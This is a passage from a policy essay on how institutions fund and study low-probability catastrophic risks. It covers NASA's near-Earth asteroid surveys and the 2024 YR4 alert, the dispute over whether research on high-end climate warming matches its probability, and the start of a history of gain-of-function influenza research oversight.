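That case came from the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel. In 1980 they reported that the clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out contained unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about 10 km across had raised enough dust to block out the sun. Around 1990, geologists identified a crater of the right age and size at Chicxulub in Mexico.

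In 1989 an asteroid passed close to the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress then asked NASA to study how to find such objects. The resulting Spaceguard report of 1992 proposed six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but nobody funded them. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet, Shoemaker–Levy 9, hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. The House of Representatives asked for a plan to catalogue the larger near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets that come within about 50 million km of the Earth's orbit). In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across within ten years, with a budget of roughly $4 million a year.

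Late in 2004, astronomers briefly gave an asteroid called Apophis almost a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. The next year Congress set a harder target, this time in law, of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. It also made detecting such objects one of NASA's legal purposes, but provided no money for the task. In 2007 NASA told Congress it could not afford to start a new programme.

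### Estimating what nobody has found

To know whether it has found 90% of the asteroids, NASA has to estimate how many there are, including those nobody has seen. One method is to check how often surveys detect asteroids that are already catalogued. Suppose a telescope detects 200 asteroids above 140 metres, and 90 of them are already catalogued. The catalogue is then about 45% complete, and if it lists 11,000 asteroids of that size, the total is about 24,000. This method tends to overestimate completeness, because the catalogued asteroids are often the ones that are easiest to detect. Astronomers use simulated surveys to correct for that.

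Size is uncertain too. Most telescopes measure reflected sunlight, and a small pale asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. The standard formula for the diameter is

D = 1329 km × 10^(−H/5) ÷ √p,

where H is the asteroid's brightness at a standard distance (a higher number means fainter) and p is the fraction of sunlight it reflects. An asteroid with an H of 24.14 is 88 metres across if it reflects 5% of the light and about 40 metres if it reflects 25%. The larger body would have 11 times the volume of the smaller one. Infrared telescopes reduce this uncertainty because they detect the heat an asteroid gives off, which depends less on how dark it is.

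By 2011, astronomers using a NASA infrared telescope estimated that searches had found 93% of the roughly 980 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. NASA had therefore met its 1998 goal, two or three years late. None of the known asteroids of this size is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. If the chance of such an impact was 0.02% per century before anyone looked, and 7% of the asteroids were still unknown, the remaining chance was about 0.0014% per century, or one in 70,000. Comets from the outer solar system add a little to this risk.

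Most of that reduction came from learning that particular asteroids would miss Earth, which they would have done without the search. A search prevents harm only in the unlikely case that it finds an asteroid on course to hit Earth and someone can deflect it. NASA tested deflection in September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour.

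The first survey was still a bargain at about $50 million over 12 years. There was roughly a 0.018% chance that one of the asteroids it found would be on course to hit Earth within a century. If engineers could deflect any such asteroid cheaply, the survey was worth its cost as long as an impact would do more than $280 billion of damage. That is under 0.3% of a year's world output, and a global disaster would cost far more.

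The case for the 140-metre survey is less clear-cut. A common estimate is that an object of at least that size strikes about once in 20,000 years, or a 0.5% chance per century, and most would devastate a region rather than the world. NEO Surveyor, the space telescope NASA is building for this search, will cost about $1.6 billion. If it raised the share of these objects found from 45% to 90%, the additional objects would account for a 0.225% chance of an impact per century. For the telescope to be worth its price, the average impact would have to do about $710 billion in damage, the value of 71,000 lives at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. An impact near a large city could easily do that much damage, but most impacts would be in the ocean or on thinly populated land.

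NASA missed the 2020 deadline. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), searches had found 24% of the objects by September 2014 and about 45% by April 2025. At that pace, they would reach 90% around 2048. NASA hopes that NEO Surveyor, together with telescopes on the ground, will reach 90% within 10 to 12 years of its launch.

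### A 3% chance of impact in 2032

For a few weeks in 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 was a mid-range risk. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and automated monitoring systems in Europe and the United States soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. Within days it reached level 1 on the Torino scale. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how astronomers tracked it.

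Astronomers adopted the Torino scale at a meeting in Turin in 1999 to tell the public how seriously to take a possible impact. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of a collision with its energy. Level 1 covers routine discoveries that pose no unusual danger. Levels 2 to 4 cover objects that merit astronomers' attention. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of an impact that could cause local destruction, and level 4 means at least a 1% chance of regional devastation. Only the asteroid Apophis has ever reached level 4. Levels 5 to 7 cover threatening objects, and levels 8 to 10 cover certain collisions of increasing severity.

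The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1% on 27 January 2025, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). That moved it to level 3 on the Torino scale and triggered several threshold rules, which set in advance how to respond to a given estimate or finding. When an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, NASA has to tell the White House, Congress and other departments. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and astronomers that NASA coordinates, also has to tell the United Nations. The network issued its first such notice on 29 January.

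Under a separate rule, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies, should start planning possible missions when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. Estimates at the time put 2024 YR4 at 40 to 90 metres, so it was unclear whether it met the size threshold. The guidelines recommend preparing people on the ground only once the chance passes 10% and the impact is less than 20 years away.

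The probability of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, as The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) reported. NASA's acting administrator chaired a meeting with other agencies, some of whose officials were only a few weeks into their jobs and needed the situation explained. Most of the response, though, was further observation. Micheli and colleagues found one earlier image, from two days before the discovery, that helped determine the orbit. A full moon stopped observations for about a week in mid-February. Afterwards, some of the world's largest telescopes took the measurements that ruled out an impact.

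The asteroid was moving away throughout this time. When the warning network issued its notice, 2024 YR4 was more than 150 times fainter than at its discovery, and only larger telescopes could make useful measurements. Observers had already been reporting positions almost daily for weeks, without waiting for the 1% rule. The rule mainly served to inform governments, while the network helped astronomers avoid wasting scarce time on the largest telescopes. If the asteroid had faded before astronomers settled whether it would hit Earth, nobody could have observed it again from the ground until 2028, four years before the possible impact.

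An impact probability often rises before it falls, and the later question of whether 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon shows why. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) estimates where the asteroid will cross an imaginary plane through the Earth. It would hit the Moon only if it crossed within a strip 2,630 km wide. After the 2025 observations, the best estimate was about 9,800 km from the middle of that strip, with a standard error of 23,000 km. A bell curve with those values gives a 4.2% chance of impact, close to the published 4%. If new observations had halved the error without moving the estimate, the probability would have risen to 6.3%. Instead, James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 moved the estimate to 21,400 km from the middle and cut the error to 720 km, which ruled out an impact. The paper also rules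 out any collision with the Earth for the next 100 years.

The miss was consistent with the earlier estimate, since 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss if the estimates are well calibrated. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts the diameter at about 61 metres, which gives the asteroid roughly 40 times the volume of the object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people. A direct hit could have destroyed a city but would not have threatened civilization. It made sense to wait before building a spacecraft, because decisive evidence was probably weeks away and the possible impact was almost eight years away. Waiting is much harder to justify for a danger that may give no such warning.

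### Where the money came from

NASA's spending on asteroid detection stayed between $3 million and $5 million a year for about 12 years after 1998. It was $3.3 million in 2008 and $137.8 million in 2023, about 42 times as much. The arguments for searching had hardly changed, so Casey Dreier looked for a political explanation in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), comparing budget requests with what else NASA was doing at the time. Dreier works on space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration.

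| Event or need | Official decision | Money |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid passes close to the Earth, 1989 | Congress orders the Spaceguard study | No sustained programme |
| A comet hits Jupiter, 1994 | The House asks for a survey of objects over 1 km | About $4 million a year from 1998 |
| Apophis alert, 2004 | Congress sets the 140-metre target in 2005 | Still about $4 million a year until 2009 |
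| NASA needs a new destination for astronauts, 2010 | The White House chooses an asteroid | Yearly request rises from $3.8 million to $20.8 million |
| Chelyabinsk explosion, 2013 | A House bill repeats the 140-metre target in 2014 | Request doubles to $40.5 million, but officials had settled it before the explosion |
| A laboratory in Maryland needs a new mission, 2017 | Congress pays for early work on DART | Spending rises from $60 million in 2017 to over $150 million in 2019 |

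New policy usually followed alarming events, but most of the money came when the work helped with something else that NASA or Congress wanted. In its 2011 budget request, NASA justified the fivefold rise partly by saying that astronauts might visit some of the asteroids it found. The doubling for 2014 accompanied a plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, which required NASA to find a suitable one first. Congress began paying for DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that would manage DART was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to work on next.

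This explanation fits the dates well, but it rests on only three large increases, and NASA has so many aims that a historian could probably find one to match almost any rise in spending. The 2011 request also cited a National Research Council report from early 2010 that described what larger budgets would achieve. Dreier does have good evidence against the popular explanation that the Chelyabinsk explosion caused a budget increase, because officials had already agreed to the increase before the explosion.

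### Why NEO Surveyor lost to science missions

NEO Surveyor's team first submitted an earlier version, the Near-Earth Object Camera, to NASA's Discovery competition, in which teams propose missions costing roughly $500 million to $1 billion and reviewers choose largely on scientific value. The camera reached the final round and won money for further design, but NASA never selected it. It would have produced some good science, but its main purpose was to list dangerous objects, while its rivals offered new knowledge about planets. The reviewers probably judged it correctly by the competition's criteria, which gave little weight to preventing harm.

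The NASA Office of Inspector General found the same disadvantage throughout the agency. NASA classifies planetary defence as applied science but puts it in a directorate devoted mainly to exploration. This supports the view that incentives inside science have to change first.

The solution was a protected budget, which can be spent on only one purpose and need not compete with other research. The NASA Office of Inspector General says that the organization behind this budget, the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, was set up in January 2016, partly as a result of the Inspector General's 2014 audit. Some accounts give 2019 instead, probably because they confuse the office with the budget. Dreier traces the separate budget line to fiscal year 2018, and NASA formally proposed DART, the first spacecraft paid for from it, for fiscal year 2019. That year NASA also announced that it would build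 the asteroid telescope outside the Discovery competition.

The separate budget line let NEO Surveyor avoid that contest, but it didn't guarantee steady funding. NASA gave the project less than its requested budget in 2021, and in 2023 the project received $90 million of the $174.2 million it needed. Delays and renegotiated contracts helped push the estimated cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch slipped from 2026 to no later than June 2028. Despite this funding, the planetary defence office had only one full-time civil servant as of May 2025.

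In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%. It still requested $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, but wanted to cancel a spacecraft that was due to study Apophis in 2029. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress rejected nearly all the cuts, gave NEO Surveyor $300 million and kept the Apophis mission. NASA's 2022 commitment to build the telescope is the simpler explanation for its protection, though the 2024 YR4 alert, which had ended only three months before the proposal, may have helped.

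A similar fight followed over the 2027 budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule, according to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists. In November a Senate subcommittee also rejected the deep cuts to science, but the House had not yet passed its bill (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Engineers have kept building the telescope, and NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade was ready. In 2025 officials hoped to launch as early as autumn 2027, ahead of the formal deadline.

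### Whether the 2005 law worked slowly

The 2005 law may have brought money after a long delay, although Dreier's account makes it look almost useless. Congress commissioned the 2010 National Research Council report to find out how NASA could meet the law's target. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask for the money to meet it. NASA agreed, then committed funding to the NEO Surveyor telescope. In 2022 Congress told NASA to prioritize the telescope and to report every year until it reached the 90% target. The telescope's requirements also use the law's 140-metre limit. Auditors could keep pressing NASA because the target had a number and a date. They complained that several of NASA's other planetary defence goals, such as increasing its contributions to international cooperation, had no number or date.

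NASA dropped its plan to bring an asteroid to the Moon in 2017, but the search budget stayed high, which also counts against a purely political explanation. If the astronaut mission had been the only reason for the larger budget, funding should have fallen back towards $4 million. Dreier's figures show $43.9 million in 2017, $35 million in 2018, $59 million in 2019 and $41 million in 2025. The law may explain this, but so may habit, since agencies seldom give up money they already have.

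However, the law does not explain DART well, because its numerical target was for finding asteroids and DART tested how to deflect them. DART accounted for $98 million of the $157 million that NASA spent on planetary defence in 2019. The law also doesn't explain why spending stayed flat for five years and then rose in 2011. Most plausibly, NASA's other aims largely determined when the money came, and the law helped direct much of it to a telescope designed to find 140-metre asteroids. Without money, the target did little by itself, but it let auditors and legislators measure how far NASA had fallen short.

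The most direct evidence would be internal budget papers, which might show whether NASA and White House officials cited the 2005 law when they defended the search budget, and what they said when the astronaut plan ended. Researchers could also compare the United States with Europe, where governments have funded planetary defence without a similar legal target. If European spending grew about as fast from a similar starting point, the law was probably unnecessary. A second comparison could be with other deadlines that Congress has given NASA without money. If NASA eventually met most of them, the asteroid target's slow progress would look normal, and there would be less need to explain it by the astronaut plan or a laboratory in Maryland.

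The next few years will test this further. Budget projections from 2025 show planetary defence funding dropping sharply after fiscal year 2027, as work on NEO Surveyor finishes, though NASA is unlikely to reach 90% before the late 2030s. If Congress pays for enough telescopes and staff to finish the survey when no other programme needs the results, the law will deserve more of the credit. Dreier's explanation will look stronger if funding falls so far that astronomers can't follow up the asteroids NEO Surveyor finds.

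## Research on high-end climate warming and whether it matches the probability

Climate science has far more researchers and money than asteroid detection, so if it neglects high-end warming, a general shortage of funds can't be the main reason. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some have counted how often IPCC reports mention different temperatures and concluded that warming of 3 °C or more gets too little attention. Others say that studies of climate damage have relied for years on a scenario too extreme to be plausible.

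### Why a "likely" range can hide the largest risks

Future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and on how strongly the climate responds. Scientists express the response as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide (CO2). The physical science report of the IPCC's sixth assessment (2021) gives a best estimate of 3 °C. Its "likely" range, with about two-thirds of the probability, is 2.5–4 °C, and its "very likely" range, with about 90%, is 2–5 °C. Fitting a smooth curve to the best estimate and the upper limit gives about a 10% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, which is lower than the 15% Weitzman assumed in 2011 but still substantial.

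If S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming at a concentration of C parts per million (ppm) of CO2 is roughly

S × log₂(C ÷ 280),

where 280 ppm is the concentration before industrialization. At 700 ppm, a sensitivity of 3 °C gives about 4 °C of warming, while a sensitivity of 5 °C gives 6.6 °C.

In *A simple proposal to improve the contribution of IPCC WGI* (2018), the climate scientist Rowan Sutton argues that the emphasis on likely ranges misleads governments. He measures risk in the usual way, as likelihood multiplied by impact. Because damage rises steeply with climate sensitivity, risk can be greatest above the likely range. When the IPCC calls such high values "very unlikely" without describing their effects, policymakers may take this as advice to ignore them.

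Whether the largest risks lie above the likely range depends on how steeply harm rises with warming. Suppose that range has 66% of the probability and the values above it have 17%. The higher values then account for more of the expected harm than the likely range does if they are, on average, about four times as harmful. If harm rises with the square of warming, they are only about 2.3 times as harmful, compared with 3.6 times for the cube and 5.6 times for the fourth power. Sutton uses an exponential curve as an illustration and acknowledges that the result depends on this choice. Even with the square, a summary limited to the likely range would leave out sensitivities above 4 °C, which would account for about 35% of the expected harm.

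As a remedy, Sutton proposed that the IPCC's physical scientists describe a few "physically plausible high-impact scenarios", each with a probability of at most 10%, and explain what would follow if they happened. For example, the IPCC's 2013 summary said that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, was very unlikely to collapse this century. Sutton's version adds that a collapse would greatly change the climate around the North Atlantic within decades. This information was already elsewhere in the same report, so adding it to the summary would have required no new research.

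### What the temperature counts found

Jehn and colleagues counted how often different temperatures were mentioned in the IPCC's fifth assessment, from 2013–14, and in special reports up to 2020. They took their probabilities from *Climate Shock*, a 2015 book by Gernot Wagner and Weitzman. At 700 ppm of CO2, warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but accounted for just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more had a probability of 10% and accounted for under 1% of the mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C.

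In 2022 Jehn led a follow-up that covered IPCC reports back to the first assessment. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2 °C about equally. The fifth shifted towards 2 °C, and in the sixth only 14% of mentions were above it. The special report on 1.5 °C explains little of this, since leaving it out only reduced the share of mentions at 1.5 °C from 49% to 45%. The researchers also checked a sample by hand and found that 70–90% of mentions up to 4 °C were about global warming, but only 10–40% of those above 4 °C were, so the counts overstate how much the reports cover extreme warming.

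A serious problem for these comparisons is that many mentions of 1.5 °C come from work on how to cut emissions. A study of how to replace coal fast enough to limit warming to 1.5 °C also makes 4 °C less likely. Under the expected-loss view, it may be among the most useful research on the tail, yet in these comparisons it counts as evidence that the tail is neglected. A better test would include only research on climate damage. Jehn and colleagues say the gap is larger in the IPCC's reports on impacts.

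The size of the gap also depends on the assumed CO2 concentration. When Jehn and colleagues left out the special report on 1.5 °C, mentions and probabilities overlapped at 550 ppm, the level they expected if governments carried out their stated policies, but there was still a large gap at 600 ppm. Recent estimates of emissions under current policies resemble an older scenario in which CO2 reaches about 600 ppm by 2100, so 700 ppm now looks too high for a central case.

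Critics also objected that the 2015 probabilities were dated, because scientists have since narrowed the range of climate sensitivity. But the narrower range affects the chance of extreme warming much less than the concentration does. By the formula above, 6 °C of warming at 700 ppm requires a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, which still has a probability of about 9%. At 550 ppm, the chance of eventually reaching 6 °C falls to about 1%. Warming of 3 °C at 700 ppm requires a sensitivity above only 2.3 °C, so the newer range raises its probability from two-thirds to nearly 90%.

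These probabilities describe eventual warming, which may take centuries, while many IPCC passages concern the year 2100. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimates that current policies would lead to 2.9 °C of warming in 2100, with a 5–95% range of 2.2–3.9 °C. That implies a little over a 40% chance of at least 3 °C by then, compared with just over 10% of mentions. The gap is smaller than in the 2021 headline but still large, if mentions are a fair measure at all.

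### The case that researchers overstudied the extreme

The main evidence on the other side is a scenario called RCP8.5, the highest of four that climate modellers adopted around 2010. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Modellers needed scenarios quickly, and according to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, they chose four that spanned 99% of those already published. Carbon Brief's *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario* stresses that none of the four was a forecast. In RCP8.5, coal use grows roughly fivefold by 2100, and Hausfather calculates that the scenario leads to 4.9 °C of warming by then.

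Impact researchers used RCP8.5 heavily, partly because strong warming stands out from natural variation, so its effects are easier to detect in a model. Critics of Jehn's studies pointed out that IPCC charts of future crop yields, floods, fires, sea level and species loss routinely compare RCP8.5 with a low-emission scenario, and a search for temperatures can miss this work. Jehn replied that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, a much smaller change than the shift in temperatures. But this small rise suggests that research on high-end impacts held steady while the temperatures mentioned in the text fell, which is closer to the critics' view.

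Some even more pessimistic studies combined RCP8.5's emissions with SSP3, a society in which nations compete, poor countries grow slowly and people struggle to adapt. In the models, only a rich, fast-growing world that relied on fossil fuels produced emissions that high, so an SSP3 society would be too poor to cause the extreme warming these studies assumed.

In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, an article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) called this a failure of self-correction. They argued that scenarios based on an outdated picture of the recent past gave scientists and governments a misleading basis for their work. They compared the problem to breast cancer research, where erroneous studies remained in the literature and continued to mislead scientists.

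Scientists can reasonably study a scenario they consider unlikely. In E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone*, Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, compared this to buying insurance against the worst outcome. The comparison justifies some research on RCP8.5, but not treating it as the expected future. If a study describes the damage under RCP8.5 as the result of failing to act, readers may think the worst case is the likely one.

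### Why both complaints can be right

Thousands of studies could use RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, and still leave the worst consequences of warming unexamined. Most impact studies calculate how one thing, such as wheat yields or river flooding, changes under a given amount of warming. They seldom examine how a food shortage might lead to export bans, a debt crisis or a war.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) centred their case for more research on this. They proposed studying long-term extreme states of the climate, routes to mass death, the fragility of societies, and how these would combine with other dangers. One of their simpler examples is a cyclone that destroys a region's power supply just before a deadly heatwave. They defined extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100, and global catastrophic risk as the chance of losing a quarter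 of the world's population and severely disrupting systems such as food supply.

Researchers have studied how 4 °C of warming would affect maize harvests. The yearly chance that the four main maize-growing regions lose more than 10% of their production rises from 7% with 2 °C of warming to 86% with 4 °C. To find out whether such losses would cause a famine, researchers would need a different kind of study that also models grain reserves, prices, trade and government responses.

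The best count in *Climate Endgame* comes from an earlier review of papers on health and climate change, mostly from 1985 to 2013. Of 2,143 papers, only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine, migration and conflict. This is better evidence than a count of temperature mentions because it measures what the papers discussed. But it covers only one subject, and most of the papers are more than a decade old.

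Kemp and colleagues are less reliable on the probability of extreme warming. They cite the IPCC for an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C, but the IPCC's ranges imply only about a 10% chance of that, and roughly an 18% chance of exceeding 4 °C. Their argument doesn't depend on the higher figure, since a 10% chance is still well within the mid-range. They also argue that more modest warming could cause a catastrophe in a fragile society. If so, even a complete set of studies of 4 °C would miss part of the danger.

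### What the newest scenarios do with the high end

In 2026 climate scientists replaced the shared scenarios that modelling groups around the world run. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become implausible because of climate policies, recent emission trends and cheaper renewable energy. The highest of the seven new scenarios, High, has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, countries abandon their climate policies, cooperate less and return to fossil fuels.

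Hausfather ran the new and old scenarios through the same simple climate model. The High scenario reaches 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, with a range of 2.6–4.4 °C, compared with about 4.7 °C for SSP5-8.5. Its total CO2 emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about half those of SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C gap between SSP5-8.5 and current policies to real progress. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never very likely, so the 1.4 °C difference between High and SSP5-8.5 is not a measure of warming that policy has already prevented.

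*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, describes the argument that followed, in which the US president announced that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong. *Fool Us Once* (Pielke, 2026) also objects to a newspaper article by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells that called the new results "forecasts" and "pretty alarming". Pielke thinks the new set lets scientists bring RCP8.5 back into climate policy under another name.

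Pielke is right that these are not forecasts, but a very hot outcome no longer requires RCP8.5's emissions. IAMC, the consortium of researchers who model future energy use and emissions, notes in *Scenarios for CMIP7* that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 because the climate's response is uncertain. Hausfather's range for the High scenario implies about a 14% chance of this. Warming continues under High after 2100, with about a 60% chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 and a 20% chance of passing 5 °C. Even under current policies, the chance of passing 4 °C rises from about 3% in 2100 to 25% in 2150.

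Van Vuuren and colleagues give the scenarios no probabilities because researchers don't agree on a method for estimating them. This avoids false precision but leaves funders without a probability for extreme warming. Suppose a funder gives the High scenario a 20% chance and the current-policies scenario 50%, and ignores any chance of passing 4 °C in the others. The overall chance of passing 4 °C is then about 4% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. Both are mid-range risks, but they could justify quite different budgets.

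The new scenarios also assume that climate change does no damage to farming, energy use, economic growth or ecosystems. Van Vuuren and colleagues have a good reason for this, because other researchers will use the results to estimate damage and would count some of it twice if the scenarios already included it. But High therefore describes a hot world without the effects of the heat. High is based on SSP3, partly because adaptation would be hard in that pathway. This makes it a useful starting point for research on cascades, but researchers still have to do that work.

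### Why the gap may have arisen

The simplest explanation for the focus on low levels of warming is that researchers answer the questions governments ask. In 2010 governments formally adopted the goal of limiting warming to 2 °C, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement they added the aim of 1.5 °C. The shift in IPCC reports began with the fifth assessment in 2013–14, which fits the 2010 goal. The Paris Agreement came too late to have started the shift, though it probably strengthened it.

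Another explanation is scientists' caution. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and an alarming prediction that proves wrong can damage their reputation more than a mild one. Political attacks on climate scientists as alarmists add to the pressure. The IPCC's consensus procedure may also encourage caution, because authors who disagree about an extreme can most easily agree to leave it out. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected 18–59 cm of sea-level rise by the end of the century, but excluded future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists did not understand it well enough. The report disclosed this exclusion, but a reader who saw only the range would have missed the most dangerous possibility.

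Caution alone doesn't explain all the evidence. Researchers who wanted to avoid drama would hardly have made RCP8.5 a standard scenario. Researchers were also presumably just as cautious during the first four assessments as they were later, yet the IPCC then mentioned high temperatures about as often as low ones. Caution may help explain why few scientists study social collapse, but demand from governments better explains the shift towards 1.5 and 2 °C.

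*Climate science needs to take risk assessment much more seriously* (Sutton, 2019) adds an explanation based on how the field is organized. The IPCC divides its authors into working groups on physical science, impacts and cutting emissions. Physical scientists often assume that risk assessment belongs to the second group, because it requires knowledge of impacts. They also inherited from meteorology the idea that their job is to predict. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of outcomes, but nobody can do that for a century of warming. Sutton therefore wants scientists to describe what is possible and how bad it would be, even when they can't give an exact probability. That work is also hard, which is a disadvantage in a profession that rewards definite results.

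### What institutions have done

The IPCC has partly followed Sutton's advice. Its 2021 report on physical science included a section on unlikely but very high warming, and warned that sea level could rise by almost 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high and ice sheets behaved in ways scientists don't yet understand. The seventh assessment will include a chapter on such dangers.

Governments negotiated the title of that chapter in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025. Experts had proposed "Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events in the Earth system". A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, often abruptly or irreversibly. *IPCC Approves Working Group Report Outlines* (Bose, 2025), an account for the Third World Network, reports that India and Saudi Arabia called the term colloquial and wanted to replace it with "high-impact, low probability events".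 The scientists who lead the working group replied that tipping points had a large literature, and countries including Italy, Vanuatu and Senegal supported them. The compromise title lists "low-likelihood high impact events" alongside abrupt changes, and mentions tipping points only as one kind of "critical threshold".

India and Saudi Arabia also had the word "storylines" removed from the chapter's outline. Storylines are physically consistent accounts of how events might unfold, without precise probabilities. Sutton had proposed using them to describe high-impact scenarios. India argued that they oversimplify complex science and tend to be subjective. The objections added unlikely dangers to the title but removed the name of one method for studying them.

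The IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* lists what the authors should cover, including the causes of these events, early warning signs, and consequences that cascade or compound one another. This answers much of Sutton's complaint. The chapter doesn't meet Kemp and colleagues' request for a special report on catastrophic climate change, because it is part of the physical science report. A chapter can show scientists where studies are missing and encourage them to apply for grants, but the funding has to come from outside the IPCC.

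Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund ambitious, high-risk research, is paying for some of this work. In 2025 it announced £81 million over five years for a programme on forecasting tipping points, which works much like a protected budget. The teams are working towards an early warning system for the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the collapse of the subpolar gyre, a circulating current in the North Atlantic. Most of the work is on sensors, observations and models, so it should reveal more about when a threshold is near than about how societies would cope after crossing it.

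### What measure would settle the dispute

A better measure would classify studies of climate damage by what they examine. Researchers could draw a random sample of several thousand papers and convert every scenario and date into a level of global warming. A paper on RCP8.5 in 2050 would then count as a study of about 2 °C, and one on the same scenario in 2100 as a study of more than 4 °C. They should also record whether each paper considers several hazards together, how people respond, and effects that spread from one sector to another. Two people could classify each paper independently to show how far the results depend on judgement.

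If many papers covered 3 °C or more but few examined cascades, both sides would be partly right, and funders should pay for different research on high warming, not just more of it. If few papers covered 3 °C even after the conversion, Jehn's original complaint would be much stronger. Researchers should also separate extreme warming caused by high emissions from extreme warming caused by a sensitive climate. If nearly all the high-temperature papers assumed RCP8.5 and an average climate response, the field would have studied extreme warming from emissions that are now implausible and neglected extreme warming from a sensitive climate, which is still possible.

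The sample could also be used to test how well the field answers the questions that matter to governments. *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know* (Sharpe, 2019) argues that scientists should first choose an outcome people want to avoid, such as heat and humidity beyond what the human body can tolerate, and then estimate how the chance of reaching it changes over time. In the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts, Sharpe found about 26 figures that graphed impacts over time, but only four that graphed probability over time. Only two of those four used a clear physical threshold of harm, and both concerned coral. Starting from an outcome would also reduce the influence of arbitrary end dates, which is large because the chance of 4 °C under current policies rises eightfold between 2100 and 2150.

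This classification would show where the effort goes, but to judge whether high-end warming gets proportionate attention, funders would also need to know which decisions further research could change. A study of food reserves in a 4 °C world might lead governments to store more grain, while another estimate of how unlikely 6 °C is might not change any decisions. Funders could ask the agencies responsible for flood defences, food supply and emissions policy which findings would alter their plans, and compare the answers with the sample.

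## Gain-of-function research and whether a field can judge its own dangers

Virologists who make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it create a risk themselves, whereas astronomers don't create asteroids and climate scientists cause only a tiny share of global warming. These virologists know more than outsiders about the pathogen and their laboratories, but a high estimate of the risk could end their projects. Scientists have argued since 2011 about how likely such work is to start a pandemic, and their published estimates differ by a factor of tens of millions.

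### The influenza experiments and two pauses

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. They hoped to learn whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic and what warning signs to look for in wild strains.

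*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that when the teams submitted their papers, US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of advisers from outside government, to review them. The board first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 to publish the other. In June 2007 the board had approved a proposal for overseeing such research, but according to *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a 2016 commentary, the government issued no policy until the influenza papers forced it to act almost five years later.

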